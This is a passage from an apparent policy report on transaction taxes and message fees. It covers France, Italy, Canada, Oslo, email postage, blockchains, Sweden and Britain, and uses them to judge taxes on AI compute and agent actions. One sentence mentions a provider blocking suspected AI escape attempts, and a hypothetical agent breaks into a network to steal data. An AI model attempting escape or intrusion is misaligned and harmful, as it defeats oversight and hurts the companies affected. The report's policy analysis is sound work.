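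The choice of comparison shares also affects the estimate. Colliard and Hoffmann compared the French shares with Dutch and Luxembourg shares on the same exchange, but some investors switched to those shares to avoid the tax. If trading in French shares falls by 5 percent and trading in the comparison shares rises by 5 percent, the estimated fall is about 10 percent. Petrella (2015), in *A discussion of “Financial Transaction Taxes, Liquidity and Long Term Investors”*, had asked about such spillovers when the study was still a draft. Eichfelder and colleagues instead used large London and Frankfurt shares, which trade so heavily that a little diverted French trading would barely change their volume.

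The lowest estimate is also uncertain. It assumes that trading fell only in the less liquid shares, which make up about a quarter of the total. Trading in those shares fell by nearly 10 percent in the main comparison, but even that could have been chance. Estimates over a longer window may also reflect other events, such as the French presidential and parliamentary elections that spring. A lasting fall of between zero and 10 percent fits the evidence best, with most of it in the less liquid shares.

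Most of the trading was exempt, so even a small fall in the total could mean a large fall in taxed trades. If only 15 percent of trading owed the tax, a 3 percent fall in all trading could mean that a fifth of the taxed trades disappeared. A 10 percent fall would equal two-thirds of them. It is hard to believe that a 0.2 percent tax removed that many, so if the higher estimate is right, some of the fall probably came from traders who owed nothing.

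### Less revenue than the forecast

The French government first expected the tax to raise €1.5 billion a year. From 2013 to 2017 it raised between €697 million and €964 million, or 46 to 64 percent of that. (Other accounts put the original forecast at €1.1 billion or €1.6 billion.)

Because most trading is exempt, the fall in total trading doesn't show how much revenue the government lost from trades that no longer took place. Eichfelder and colleagues found only weak evidence of a lasting fall in trading, and they attribute most of the revenue shortfall to the exemptions and to investors who used them to avoid the tax. Officials could misread the revenue from an AI tax for the same reason. If it raised half the expected sum, they might conclude that it had halved the activity it targeted, when developers had mostly switched to work the tax didn't cover.

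*The Taxation of Financial Transactions* (Capelle-Blancard, 2024) concludes that in practice such taxes serve more to raise money than to regulate markets. France's decisions fit that conclusion. It raised its rate to 0.3 percent in 2017 and 0.4 percent in 2025, but kept the exemptions for market makers and same-day trades.

### Who stopped trading

Stiglitz and the Summerses hoped that a tax would drive out noise traders and make prices steadier and more accurate. Economists call this the composition effect. Opponents expected a liquidity effect, in which fewer people trade, buyers and sellers have more trouble finding each other, and prices get worse even if some of the people who left were noise traders.

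Earlier studies could measure only the two effects combined. Colliard and Hoffmann had data that sorted traders by speed and records of investment funds' holdings, so they could see which traders left. They found no support for the hope that a better mix of traders would improve the market.

High-frequency traders cut their trading the most, by 35 percent, although the tax hardly applied to them. They were reacting to the fall in other people's trading, which widened the gap between buying and selling prices (the spread) and made it less profitable for fast traders to accept other people's prices. They also had fewer price differences to exploit and fewer buyers and sellers to act as middlemen for. Fast traders may be the people whom supporters of the tax most wanted to discourage, but they cut back because the market had become less liquid, and the market did not improve when they did.

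*Sand in the Chips* (Colliard and Hoffmann, 2014), an earlier version of the research, gives more detail on the less liquid shares. The slowest traders hardly changed how much they traded. Spreads widened, prices swung more within the day, and each order moved the price further. Colliard and Hoffmann took the larger effect of each order as a sign that the remaining orders came from better-informed people. That shift, which might sound like what Stiglitz wanted, makes quoting prices riskier because whoever accepts a quote probably knows something that the quoting firm doesn't. The firm protects itself with a wider spread, so everybody pays more to trade.

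In the simulation by Cipriani and colleagues, by contrast, a larger share of informed trading brought the prices of most New York shares closer to their true values. In the less liquid French shares, the loss of trading partners seems to have outweighed the benefit of better-informed orders.

The tax changed who owned French companies. Funds that buy and sell often reduced their French holdings, and funds that hold shares for a long time increased theirs. Funds also traded less overall, especially the busiest ones. Colliard and Hoffmann think the shift could improve how the companies are run, since patient owners have more reason to supervise managers. This is the clearest success for the tax's supporters, because the Summerses had wanted managers to plan further ahead. But none of these studies measured whether managers behaved differently.

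One result from the 2014 version fits the theory badly. Index funds, which copy a whole market and make no bets on single companies, are very unlike Keynes's speculators, yet they cut their French holdings by about 17 percent relative to other funds. Colliard and Hoffmann wondered whether they did so because they had close substitutes. A fund that wants a broad range of European shares can easily buy a few more Dutch companies and a few fewer French ones. If so, which investors cut back depended partly on how easily they could switch, which has little to do with how much harm they did.

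### Whether the market got worse

Other studies found less damage. Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk compared the six months before the tax with the six months after it. They used smaller French companies and, separately, foreign companies on the same exchange as comparison groups, then repeated the test with German shares. Trading fell, but orders moved prices no more than before and volatility did not change significantly. They concluded that the tax could not serve as a Pigouvian tax on volatility, but that it did no great harm. The European Central Bank (ECB 2013) similarly found no lasting change in spreads or in price swings within the day, and thought the exemption for market makers was the most likely reason.

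These results conflict less with Colliard and Hoffmann's than they first appear to. Averages over all the taxed shares mostly reflect the large, active ones, where fast trading firms kept quoting prices. The damage Colliard and Hoffmann found was in the less liquid shares.

Eichfelder and colleagues argued that price swings within a day may not show the tax's effect, since the tax exempts same-day trades. Measured over a month, volatility was 10 percent lower for the taxed shares and 16 percent lower for the less liquid ones. This is the best evidence that the tax reduced volatility. However, their main tests, which used daily and weekly measures, found no significant change, and trying several measures makes it more likely that one will show an effect by chance.

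The less liquid shares may have become more volatile within the day because fewer people were available to absorb a large order, which would then move the price for an hour. They may also have become steadier from week to week because fewer investors were placing bets that lasted several days. Nobody has shown that this happened.

### Italy, and the French increase of 2025

Italy introduced a similar tax in March 2013, on companies worth at least €500 million. A bank's study of the first results, reported by Markets Media, found that average monthly trading grew by 4.9 percent on the Italian exchange and by 24.4 percent on rival platforms after the tax, but trading elsewhere fell by more than those two gains combined. The bank concluded that investors were trading less, rather than moving to the exchange as some had expected. It also found a smaller effect on volume in France, where investors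 could use an untaxed derivative instead. These before-and-after figures are weaker evidence than the French comparisons, because European share trading was changing for other reasons at the time.

Coelho studied both countries in *Dodging Robin Hood* (2014) and found very large responses. Investors switched to substitutes, changed the timing of their trades and exploited differences in tax treatment. Her French data covered only three weeks on each side of the tax's start date. Eichfelder and colleagues object that such a short window can't distinguish people who gave up trading from people who had traded early.

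France raised its share tax from 0.3 to 0.4 percent on 1 April 2025. *Financial Transaction Tax* (2025), a study by the French financial industry's trade association, AMAFI, found that trading in the taxed shares fell by about 13 percent relative to shares of large companies in Germany, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom. Spreads and volatility did not change significantly. The study's baseline was January and early February, before parliament adopted the increase, so buying ahead of the higher rate did not inflate it.

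There are good reasons for caution about the 13 percent estimate. Its margin of error runs from no fall to a fall of about 27 percent. The tax increase took effect a day or two before the United States announced very large tariffs, which caused turmoil in markets worldwide and may have affected French companies differently from British or German ones. The estimated effect also looks too large. On the better estimates, the 0.2 percent tax in 2012 removed at most about 10 percent of trading, or 5 percent for each tenth of a point. If the 13 percent is right, a tenth of a point in 2025 had more than twice that effect. AMAFI represents firms that lose business when people trade less, and it published the study while parliament was debating further changes to the tax.

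### When less trading is a gain

Whether less trading is good or bad depends on which trades stop. In *Optimal Financial Transaction Taxes*, Dávila (2020) works out when a tax that reduces trading makes people better off. In his model, some trades are useful, such as when a farmer passes a risk to somebody better able to bear it, or a retired couple sells shares to live on. Others are bets between people who disagree about what a share is worth. A bet creates no wealth, since one side wins what the other loses, and it leaves both with more risk than they needed.

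The tax applies to both bets and useful trades, so it discourages both. Dávila shows that a small tax is still worthwhile if people's mistaken beliefs are unrelated to their useful reasons for trading. Suppose the tax is 20 cents a trade. The useful trades it prevents were worth between zero and 20 cents to the people making them, or about 10 cents on average, because anyone who valued a trade more would pay the tax. But if a typical bet does €1 of harm by exposing people to risk, preventing it avoids the full €1 of harm.

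As the tax rises, the losses grow faster than the gains. At 40 cents, about twice as many useful trades disappear and each was worth about twice as much, so the loss is about four times as large, while the gain from preventing bets only doubles. The best rate is where a further increase would lose as much from useful trades as it would gain from preventing bets.

Dávila also gives a rule for finding that rate without knowing what anyone believes. The government should raise the tax until total trading has fallen to the level of useful trading. If 10 percent of trading consists of bets, the tax should remove 10 percent of trading. His model puts the tax rate at about 0.1 percent in that case, and at 1.05 percent if bets make up 60 percent of trading.

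The dispute over the French figures therefore affects what the rate should be. If France's 0.2 percent tax removed 10 percent of trading, and a tenth of trading was betting, the rate was about right. If it removed only 3 percent, the rate would have to rise to roughly 0.7 percent to have the same effect. These estimates are rough because most French trading was exempt and nobody knows how much of it was betting.

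Dávila finds that the government ought to subsidise trading instead of taxing it if most sellers are too optimistic about the company to sell as much as they should to reduce risk, and most buyers are too pessimistic to buy as much as they should. Such investors already trade too little. If every trade were a bet, the best tax would be high enough to end trading altogether.

The case for a tax in Dávila's model is that it improves risk sharing. He does not predict steadier prices, so the French findings on volatility, which count against Stiglitz's argument, have little bearing on Dávila's. Testing his argument would require finding out whether the trades that disappeared were bets. Colliard and Hoffmann's data group traders by speed, which is a poor indicator of betting because a fast firm may be placing bets or helping a pension fund to sell.

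### What carries over to AI

A tax on training or research compute could cause a rush before it takes effect, like the rush to trade in July 2012. Suppose a legislature passes such a tax in June and it starts in January. A laboratory that planned a large training run for February could avoid the tax by taking chips away from its customers and finishing the run in December. Its research compute would rise in the autumn and drop in the new year. An official comparing the two periods would conclude that the tax had greatly reduced research compute, although the laboratory had only done the same work two months sooner.

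An early share purchase does little harm, but an early training run could bring a dangerous model forward and leave less time to test it. Casar's token tax would start a year after becoming law, which would give developers much longer to move work ahead of the tax than France gave share traders. A legislature could reduce the problem by counting compute toward the tax from the day a bill is published. A charge on API calls is less open to early buying because customers can't get next year's answers in advance, although they could buy prepaid credit before the tax started if the law taxed the sale of credit rather than its use.

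French investors responded unevenly to the tax, and AI users would too. Funds that traded often or had an easy substitute left most readily. A small firm with a marginal use for a model, or one that can switch to an open-weight model, fits that description better than a frontier laboratory does. The fast traders' losses also suggest that an exemption may not protect the people it is meant for. An independent firm that tests models for safety might pay no tax and still lose work if its taxed clients cut their budgets.

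A fall in total use could hide all of this. Suppose 95 percent of AI compute goes to harmless work and 5 percent to dangerous research, and a tax cuts the harmless work by 10 percent and the dangerous research by 1 percent. Total compute falls by almost 10 percent, but nearly all the dangerous research continues, and its share of the total rises to 5.5 percent. By Dávila's reasoning, a very small tax might still do some good, because the harmless uses it prevented would be worth little. A tax high enough to stop the research would also prevent harmless uses worth a great deal.

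An API provider could measure the difference by adding a surcharge for a few thousand randomly chosen customers and comparing each kind of use with that of its other customers. If forgotten loops and the requests that its classifiers flag fell by more than ordinary work, the charge would be removing the right activity. To avoid the French mistake, the provider would have to start the surcharge without notice or use a baseline from before the announcement.

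Research compute is much harder to study. The French tax covered 109 companies, and researchers could compare them with a similar number of untaxed ones. There are only a handful of frontier laboratories, and one laboratory's compute use may drop after it finishes a large run, whether or not there is a tax. Officials would need monthly records of chip-hours, divided between experiments, training and customer service, starting well before anyone proposed the tax. Even then, they would probably learn more from a list of the experiments each laboratory cancelled, with its reasons, than from the totals, because they could see whether the tax had stopped work on the most dangerous capabilities or only projects that were barely worth doing.

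## What charges per message did to trading programs and spam bots

Share taxes fall on people and investment funds as well as machines. A charge on agent actions is closer to the fees that some exchanges and governments have put on trading programs' messages, and to an old plan to require postage on email. Both target programs that can send thousands of messages at almost no cost, and whose owners can rewrite them when the price changes.

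A trading program sends a message whenever it places, changes or cancels an order. Most of these messages never lead to a trade.

### Canada's charge on every message

IIROC, the body that supervises share trading in Canada, used to recover its costs by charging only for completed trades. On 1 April 2012, it began charging for every message as well. In the first month, the fee came to about 0.022 Canadian cents per message, plus 5.5 cents per trade. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, compared March with April for 248 companies on the Toronto Stock Exchange and found that message traffic dropped by about 30 percent.

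Of the 3,516 trader codes in the data, 94 sent about 82 percent of the messages. Each of the 94 sent 250,000 messages on an average day and took part in about 5,000 trades. At 0.022 cents each, 250,000 messages cost $55.

The fee was small, but Malinova and colleagues think traders cut their traffic by almost a third because they didn't know it would be small. IIROC divided up its costs at the end of each month according to how many messages everyone had sent, so nobody knew the rate in advance, and a trader who carried on while others withdrew might have faced a large bill. Some of the 30 percent fall was therefore probably a response to uncertainty, and a tax with a published rate of 0.022 cents might have reduced traffic much less. A second study of the same fee, *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019), found that high-frequency traders' daily messages fell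 by about 20 percent.

Most of the heavy senders seem to have been market makers. Registered market makers had exemptions, but the fast trading firms that did the same job informally did not. If such a firm offers to buy a share at $9.99 and sell it at $10.01, and news then raises the share's value to $10.05, somebody can buy at $10.01 before the firm updates its offer, and the firm loses 4 cents. Because each update now costs money, the firm makes fewer of them, takes such losses more often, and widens its spread (the gap between its buying and selling prices) to cover them. In April spreads were 9 percent wider, and the cost of accepting a quoted price rose by about 35 cents on a $10,000 trade.

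Electronic traders paid over 95 percent of IIROC's fees after the change, up from around 80 percent before it. But some of the cost fell on investors who sent hardly any messages. Large institutions paid wider spreads when they accepted a quoted price, although their overall returns within the day did not change. Small investors paid no more in spreads, but they did worse on orders they left waiting in the market, and their overall returns fell.

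The evidence on who lost is weaker than the evidence that messages fell. Another version of the study, Malinova, Park and Riordan's *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (2012), puts the rise in spreads at 13 percent and the rise in small investors' costs at 9 percent. The comparison also covers only two months and includes no untaxed Canadian shares. However, Malinova and colleagues cite later work by Lepone and Sacco, who found wider spreads on a smaller Canadian trading venue over 19 months.

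AI agents that check before they act could respond as the market makers did. A purchasing agent might look up a supplier's price and stock every minute. If each lookup costs money, its owner may tell it to look once an hour, and more of its orders will then be based on old information.

### Oslo's charge above a threshold

On 1 September 2012, the Oslo Stock Exchange began charging trading firms for excess messages. Each month, a firm paid 0.05 kroner, a little under one US cent, for every message beyond 70 per order executed. To avoid penalising market makers, the exchange did not count orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second, or changes that improved an order's price or size. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2017), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, compare the charge to a congestion toll, which aims to move drivers out of the rush hour and only incidentally raises money.

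The exemptions halve the number of messages that count against a typical market maker. When a share's price rises, the market maker raises both its buying offer and its selling offer. Only the new selling offer counts, because the higher buying offer gives sellers a better price. A program that posts large orders to mislead other traders and cancels them immediately gets no such exemption. The exchange also ignored executed orders worth less than 500 kroner, so a firm could not earn a bigger allowance by making tiny trades.

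Jørgensen and colleagues wrote in a 2014 version of their study that traders "quickly adjusted their behavior to avoid paying". In the later version, they calculated each firm's ratio of messages to trades in each share. In the 64 cases where this ratio was above 50 in May, it had fallen by an average of 36 percent by September. They found no significant change in spreads, price swings or the quantity of shares on offer that they could attribute to the charge.

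The fall of 36 percent probably overstates the effect, since unusually high ratios tend to be lower when measured again. Jørgensen and colleagues compared shares with high and low ratios and found a relative drop of about 11 messages per trade, which could have been due to chance. The exchange also shortened its trading day by an hour that September. And those 64 cases were out of a total of 2,375, so the charge may have done no damage partly because it affected so few traders. Even so, the Oslo design looks better than the Canadian one, because it left the useful messages free.

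### Italy and France

Italy tried two charges. The first was a fee that the Milan exchange introduced at the regulator's request, as *Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?* (Capelle-Blancard, 2015) describes. The second was a tax, which *Financial Transaction Taxes in the European Union* (Hemmelgarn, Nicodème and colleagues, 2016) discusses alongside a similar French one.

| Charge | What a trader could do free | Rate beyond that |
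|---|---|---|
| Milan exchange fee, April 2012 | 100 orders per trade each day | 1 to 2.5 euro cents per order, up to €1,000 a day |
| Italian tax, March 2013 | Change or cancel up to 60% of orders within half a second | 0.02% of the order's value |
| French tax, August 2012 | Cancel up to 80% of orders | 0.01% of the order's value |

Cancelling a €10,000 order beyond the free allowance would cost €2 in Italy and €1 in France. The Italian charge is roughly ten thousand times Canada's fee per message.

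Researchers disagree about the effects of the Milan exchange's fee. A study by Friederich and Payne found that spreads widened by 15 percent. The fee had no exemptions for orders that helped other traders, which Jørgensen and colleagues think may explain the widening. But Capelle-Blancard compared Italian shares with German ones and found no meaningful effect on liquidity or volatility. He notes that the daily limit of €1,000 per firm greatly weakened the fee. Once a firm reached the limit, its further orders that day were free.

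The effect of the 2013 tax on trading programs is harder to isolate, because Italy began taxing share purchases on the same day. Capelle-Blancard found that trading volume fell temporarily after the two taxes began, with no net effect on spreads. He also cites the European Union's market regulator, which estimated that high-frequency traders sent about half of all orders in Milan in May 2013. The share was about the same in London, which had no such tax. Without a figure from before the taxes began in March, this is only weak evidence about the tax's effect, but it had evidently not driven the programs out of Milan.

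Italy's public accounts do not show how much the charge on trading programs raised. The Ministero dell'Economia e delle Finanze's *Appendici statistiche al Bollettino 288* (2026) records revenue of €546 million in 2024 and €710 million in 2025 for the whole transaction tax, with no separate line for that charge. The government first forecast €1 billion a year from the tax, but a Treasury adviser later expected only €350 million to €400 million for 2014, according to Blitz Quotidiano's report on a parliamentary conference about the tax.

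The French charge on cancelled orders raised nothing in 2012. Accounts differ on who had to pay it. Colliard and Hoffmann describe it as a tax on traders who reside in France, and the Tax Policy Center says it covered only operations in France. Hemmelgarn and colleagues, however, write that it applied to everyone in the French market. The narrower reading would explain the lack of revenue, since a firm running its programs from London would have owed nothing.

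Italy exempted market making, as France did, but Hemmelgarn and colleagues point out that officials struggle to distinguish market making from a firm's trading for its own profit. A fast trading firm often does both with the same program.

The Tax Policy Center thought the French charge was more focused than an ordinary transaction tax because it would restrict "layering", in which a trader enters fictitious orders to move a price and then cancels them. But the charge did not cover other potentially harmful behaviour, such as orders entered by mistake. A mistaken order that goes through is a completed trade, so it lowers the share of orders that the trader cancels.

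### Why a charge can work without raising money

A charge that applies only above a threshold can change what programs do and still raise no money. Suppose a trading program in Oslo would normally execute 1,000 orders in a month and send 80,000 messages that count toward the charge. The first 70,000 are free, so its owner would owe 500 kroner for the other 10,000. The owner can avoid this by dropping the 10,000 least useful messages, or by leaving those orders in the market for more than a second so that they don't count. The exchange then collects nothing, but the number of messages it wanted to discourage has fallen by an eighth.

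The owner has no reason to cut messages below 70,000, because messages below that threshold are free. In Canada, the charge began with the first message, so traders saved a little money on every message they dropped. A threshold suits a government that wants to stop an extreme pattern of use. If the government wants less of the activity in general, charging from the first unit works better.

France's zero revenue is therefore weak evidence about whether the charge worked. Trading programs may have cancelled fewer orders to stay under the 80 percent threshold, they may have been under it all along, or their owners may not have been subject to the tax. Officials would need the order records to find out.

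A threshold could make a charge on AI agents much less burdensome. A provider might charge nothing for ordinary requests and 3 cents each time an agent repeats an identical request within ten seconds, with the first hundred repeats each day free. An agent stuck in a loop would soon run up a bill, while an agent working through a long task would pay nothing. The charge would succeed if it led owners to fix their loops, even if it raised no money.

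### Postage for email

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that, instead of charging money for each email, a system could require the sender's computer to solve a puzzle. An ordinary user would hardly notice the work, but it would limit how many messages a spammer could send each day.

In Hashcash, a well-known version by Adam Back, the sender's computer takes the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number, and runs them through a function that turns them into a scrambled string of digits. It keeps changing the number until the string begins with enough zeros. Finding such a number takes a great many attempts, but the recipient can check it by running the function once. Because the address is part of the puzzle, a spammer can't reuse the answer for another recipient.

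Charging money would have been simpler but expensive. At one cent per email, the total bill would have been $91 billion a year, according to Laurie and Clayton's slides (2004). That is consistent with the 25 billion legitimate emails people were then sending each day.

The puzzle had to be hard enough to make spam unprofitable but easy enough for everyone else. Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated whether any difficulty level would do both. A computer bought to send spam cost about $1 a day, including electricity and an internet connection. Advertisers paid around 0.005 cents per email, so a spammer had to send 20,000 a day from each computer to break even. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds would limit each computer to that number, since a day has 86,400 seconds.

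But the price of spam could rise if there was less of it. It had once been 0.1 cents per email, and at that price 2,000 emails a day would cover the cost of the computer and leave the spammer $1 in profit. To hold spammers to 2,000 a day, each email would need a puzzle that takes 43 seconds to solve. Spammers would buy fast computers, and even the best puzzles available took four times as long on a slow one. An honest sender with a slow computer could therefore send only about 500 emails a day, which is about eight times the 60 legitimate emails that the average computer sent, not counting mailing lists.

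Spammers also used other people's computers, which they had taken over with viruses. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million of these. Spam would stay down to 1 percent of legitimate email only if each hijacked computer sent no more than 250 messages a day, which meant the puzzle would have to take almost six minutes per message. Laurie and Clayton then checked these limits against the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

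| Spammers' computers | Time per puzzle | Honest senders over the daily limit | Honest senders over the hourly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought | 43 seconds | 0.62% | 5% |
| Hijacked | 346 seconds | 1.56% | 13% |

The hourly figures matter because a spammer's computer runs all night, while many people switch theirs on, send a batch of email and switch it off. People would not adopt a system that blocks one honest sender in twenty, let alone one in eight.

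Postage would also have stopped the wrong spam first, driving out low-profit advertisers before sellers of fake medicines. Spam led to about one sale for every 33,000 emails, so postage of 0.1 cents per email would have cost the advertiser $33 per sale. An advertiser who made $10 per sale would have given up. Laurie and Clayton mention fake medicines that cost $2.50 to make and sold for $59.95. Their sellers could have paid the $33 and still made a good profit.

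Dwork herself later agreed that hijacked computers had made the scheme unusable, according to CircleID. An attacker who steals the password to a company's AI account also avoids the charge, because the company gets the bill. The researchers Camp and Liu tried to make email postage workable by taking each sender's reputation into account. A computer that began sending email for the first time was at least 95 percent likely to be sending spam. An AI provider could similarly charge new accounts more than old ones with a clean record. This would hurt fewer honest users, but it would not help against a thief using an old account.

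### Fees on blockchains

Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, charge money for each transaction. Bots that look for brief price differences between markets are among their heaviest users. Only the first bot to trade on a difference profits, and the rest often pay a fee for a failed attempt.

Suppose a gap is worth $1 and every attempt has the same chance of being first. With 100 attempts, each is worth 1 cent on average, so if the fee is also 1 cent, another attempt would lose money on average. If the fee falls to a tenth of a cent, bots can make 1,000 attempts before reaching that point. Automated spam did grow on some blockchains after fees fell.

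At either fee the bots pay $1 in total, and one of them still profits from the price gap. The higher fee removes 900 useless attempts, which helps everyone else on the network, but it doesn't prevent the trade. A charge on AI agents competing for concert tickets would have the same effect. The ticket office would receive far fewer requests, but an agent would still buy the tickets.

### The charge and the gain per action

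Like a tax on share trades, a charge per message stops whatever earns less than the charge, whether or not it does harm.

The table compares two hypothetical agents. The first sends a million messages, each worth a tenth of a cent to its owner, or $1,000 in all. The second breaks into a company's network in ten steps and steals data worth $100,000, or $10,000 per step. The table leaves out their other costs.

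| Charge per action | Bill for a million messages | Does the first agent go ahead? | Bill for ten steps | Does the second agent go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 cents | $500 | Yes | Half a cent | Yes |
| 1 cent | $10,000 | No | 10 cents | Yes |
| $100 | $100 million | No | $1,000 | Yes |
| $20,000 | $20 billion | No | $200,000 | No |

A charge of 1 cent stops the first agent whether it sends fraudulent offers or reminders about dental appointments. Stopping the second agent requires a charge of more than $10,000 per action, and at that rate nobody could afford to have an agent send an email.

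The charge works better against attacks that need many attempts. If the second agent had to guess a million passwords, each guess would be worth only 10 cents, and a charge of 11 cents would make the theft unprofitable. But 11 cents is a hundred times what each message is worth to the first agent, so the charge would end a lot of harmless automation too. It also wouldn't stop the theft if the attacker used a stolen account, or if a better model needed only a thousand guesses.

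A very high charge on dangerous actions alone, such as copying another company's confidential files, would work only if someone could recognise those actions before they ran. A provider able to recognise them could block them instead, as Anthropic already does with suspected escape attempts.

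## Where taxed trading and computing moved

When a tax drives an activity abroad, the taxing country has less of it, but the world may have as much as before. The country loses revenue. If the tax was meant to make AI development safer, the greater loss is that inspectors can no longer reach research that laboratories have moved abroad. Taxes on share trading have had opposite results. Sweden's helped to drive much of the trading in its largest companies to London within a few years, while investors all over the world still pay Britain's.

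### Sweden's tax on brokers

Sweden had a stamp duty on share purchases from 1908 until 1979. On 1 January 1984 it began taxing share trades again, at 0.5 percent each for the buyer and the seller. Campbell and Froot (1994) write in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes* that the party behind the tax objected to bright young people earning so much for work that seemed unproductive, not to trading itself. In *Throwing sand in the gears*, a study from Sweden's central bank, Barr and Sellin say the main reason was the government's need for revenue. The rate doubled in July 1986, so an investor who bought shares and later sold them paid 2 percent in all.

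The tax applied to the services of Swedish brokers. A New York fund buying shares in the telephone company Ericsson owed the tax if it used a Stockholm broker, but not if it used a London broker.

*Financial Transactions Taxes*, a Canadian parliamentary paper, reports that 60 percent of trading in the 11 most active classes of Swedish shares moved to London after the government announced the higher rate. Those classes made up half of all Swedish share trading, so 30 percent of the total had left. By 1990, more than half of the total had left. Campbell and Froot cite the main study of the tax, *Transaction taxes and the behavior of the Swedish stock market* (Umlauf, 1993), as further evidence that the tax reduced trading in Stockholm.

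Campbell and Froot's own figures, which start in 1988, show a smaller shift. They compare Stockholm's share of trading in large Swedish companies with the shares of London and New York.

| | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on buying and then selling | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1% until December | None |
| Stockholm's share, all shares | 61% | 57% | 56% | 52% | 56% |
| Stockholm's share, shares that foreigners could own | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% | 50% |

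These averages count every company equally, so they understate the loss. Only 27 percent of trading in Ericsson, the most heavily traded company, took place in Stockholm in 1988.

The figures for 1992 only partly fit the usual account of Sweden's tax. After a year without the tax, half the trading in shares that foreigners could own still took place abroad. London had probably attracted some of that trading for other causes, and its brokers had no reason to stop dealing in Swedish shares when the tax ended. But Stockholm regained ten percentage points of the trading in a single year, which suggests the tax had driven some of it away.

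Records of what large American investors paid show that they quickly learned to avoid the tax. In 1987 they paid an average of 1.36 percent to buy and sell Swedish shares, about two-thirds of the official rate. By 1990 they paid 0.26 percent, although the rate hadn't changed. The tax had changed where they traded and which brokers they used, but they traded Swedish shares about as much as before.

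Swedish investors found it harder to leave because they had to set up a company or a legal residence abroad and pay three times the usual tax on money they moved there. Campbell and Froot conclude that these investors mostly responded by trading less. The tax therefore reduced trading most among the investors who were least able to move.

In January 1989 Sweden extended the tax to bonds and other debt, after the city of Stockholm and an insurance company had together lost 750 million kronor on interest-rate futures and options. The rates were tiny (buying and selling 1 million kronor of five-year bonds cost 300 kronor in tax), yet in the first week bond trading was about 85 percent lower than in the summer of 1987, and trading in futures on bonds and short-term government debt was 98 percent lower. Barr and Sellin report that turnover in the money market fell from about 1,750 billion kronor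 in 1988 to 532 billion in 1989. Little of this trading went abroad, because investors found untaxed contracts at home that served the same purpose.

The government had expected 1.5 billion kronor a year from the bond tax but received about 50 million. The share tax raised 4 billion kronor by 1988, but the Canadian paper reports that a fall in capital gains tax revenue almost cancelled this out. Sweden ended the bond tax in April 1990 and the share tax in December 1991. By then the government's budget was balanced, and ministers worried that small companies could not raise money in a market with so little trading.

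### Britain's tax on ownership

Britain taxes the transfer of ownership of British shares, whoever the broker is. The rate has been 0.5 percent since 1986. The American investors who learned to avoid Sweden's tax paid close to the full British rate from 1987 to 1992.

The British government plans to replace its two share taxes with a single tax at the same rate in 2027. The draft law, *Finance Bill (Future Measures)*, covers shares in companies incorporated in the United Kingdom, wherever the trade takes place and wherever the buyer and seller live. It also forbids anyone to register a transfer without confirmation of the tax. A buyer in Singapore can avoid British brokers and exchanges, but still needs British law to recognise the purchase.

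The British tax has lasted, although in 1990 the government intended to abolish it. HMRC, the tax authority, collected £4.7 billion from share purchases in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026*.

Investors can still avoid the tax on each trade by paying more up front. A bank can hold British shares and issue depositary receipts, which are claims on those shares that people can trade in New York without paying the tax. Putting shares into this arrangement costs 1.5 percent, three times the usual rate, so it is worthwhile only if people expect to trade the shares more than three times. In the second half of 1992, the receipts accounted for 16 percent of all trading in British shares.

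The tax probably slowed trading, because most investors couldn't avoid it by moving. Campbell and Froot cite estimates that a 10 percent rise in the cost of trading reduces it by 10 to 17 percent in the long run. The tax made up about half the cost of trading British shares, so these estimates imply that it cut trading by more than half. That seems too high, given the much weaker response in France, and Campbell and Froot note that few such estimates allow for investors switching to substitutes.

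Britain's method also has a weakness. The tax follows the share, but a new company can avoid it by incorporating in another country, so Britain still has to compete for new companies. Last year the government exempted shares in newly listed companies from the tax for three years (UK government, *Stamp Duty Reserve Tax*, 2025).

The difference between Sweden and Britain suggests that a friction tax survives migration if it applies to something people still need after they move. Sweden taxed trades made through Swedish brokers, so investors could avoid the tax by buying Swedish shares through brokers elsewhere. Britain taxes the transfer of legal ownership, which investors in British shares need wherever they trade.

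### Bitcoin miners

Computing has moved between countries too. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines to earn new coins, and electricity is their main running cost. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimated that China's share of world mining fell from about three-quarters in September 2019 to under half by the spring of 2021. The Chinese government then began shutting miners down, and the centre's estimate for July was zero. By August the United States had about 35 percent of world mining and Kazakhstan about 18 percent.

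But in September the estimate for China jumped back to about 22 percent, and it was still 21 percent in January 2022. Nobody could have built that much capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers concluded that many miners had never stopped and had hidden their location by routing their connections through other countries.

In January 2022 Kazakhstan began charging cryptocurrency miners 1 tenge, about a fifth of a US cent, per kilowatt-hour. The country's share of global Bitcoin mining was about 13 percent that month, down from 18 percent the previous August. The charge can't explain much of that fall, because miners also faced power shortages and a national internet shutdown.

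Bitcoin mining shows that an industry can move a lot of computing across borders within months, and hide some of what stays. But a mining machine can work on its own almost anywhere with power and a modest internet connection, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips with fast links between them, in a building with heavy cooling. Electricity is also a smaller share of costs for AI developers than for miners. If a chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts and power costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity makes up about 5 percent of a $2 chip-hour.

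### New Jersey's exchanges

In 2020 New Jersey considered a bill to tax the computing behind stock trades at a quarter of a cent per transaction. Many American share trades pass through data centres in the state. Loyola University Chicago's *The Problem With Financial Transaction Taxes* explains that the tax would have applied to anyone who processed at least 10,000 transactions through electronic equipment in New Jersey. The tax on a billion transactions a day would have been $2.5 million a day.

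The New York Stock Exchange responded by running one of its smaller exchanges from outside New Jersey from 28 September to 2 October. An executive then told lawmakers that being near New York City no longer mattered, according to InvestmentNews' *NYSE threatens to move out of New Jersey if trade tax is imposed* (2020). The business association NJBIA reported that Nasdaq also temporarily moved an exchange to Chicago. All 16 exchanges took part in a weekend test from Chicago, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. market could benefit if exchanges exit New Jersey*. The bill never became law.

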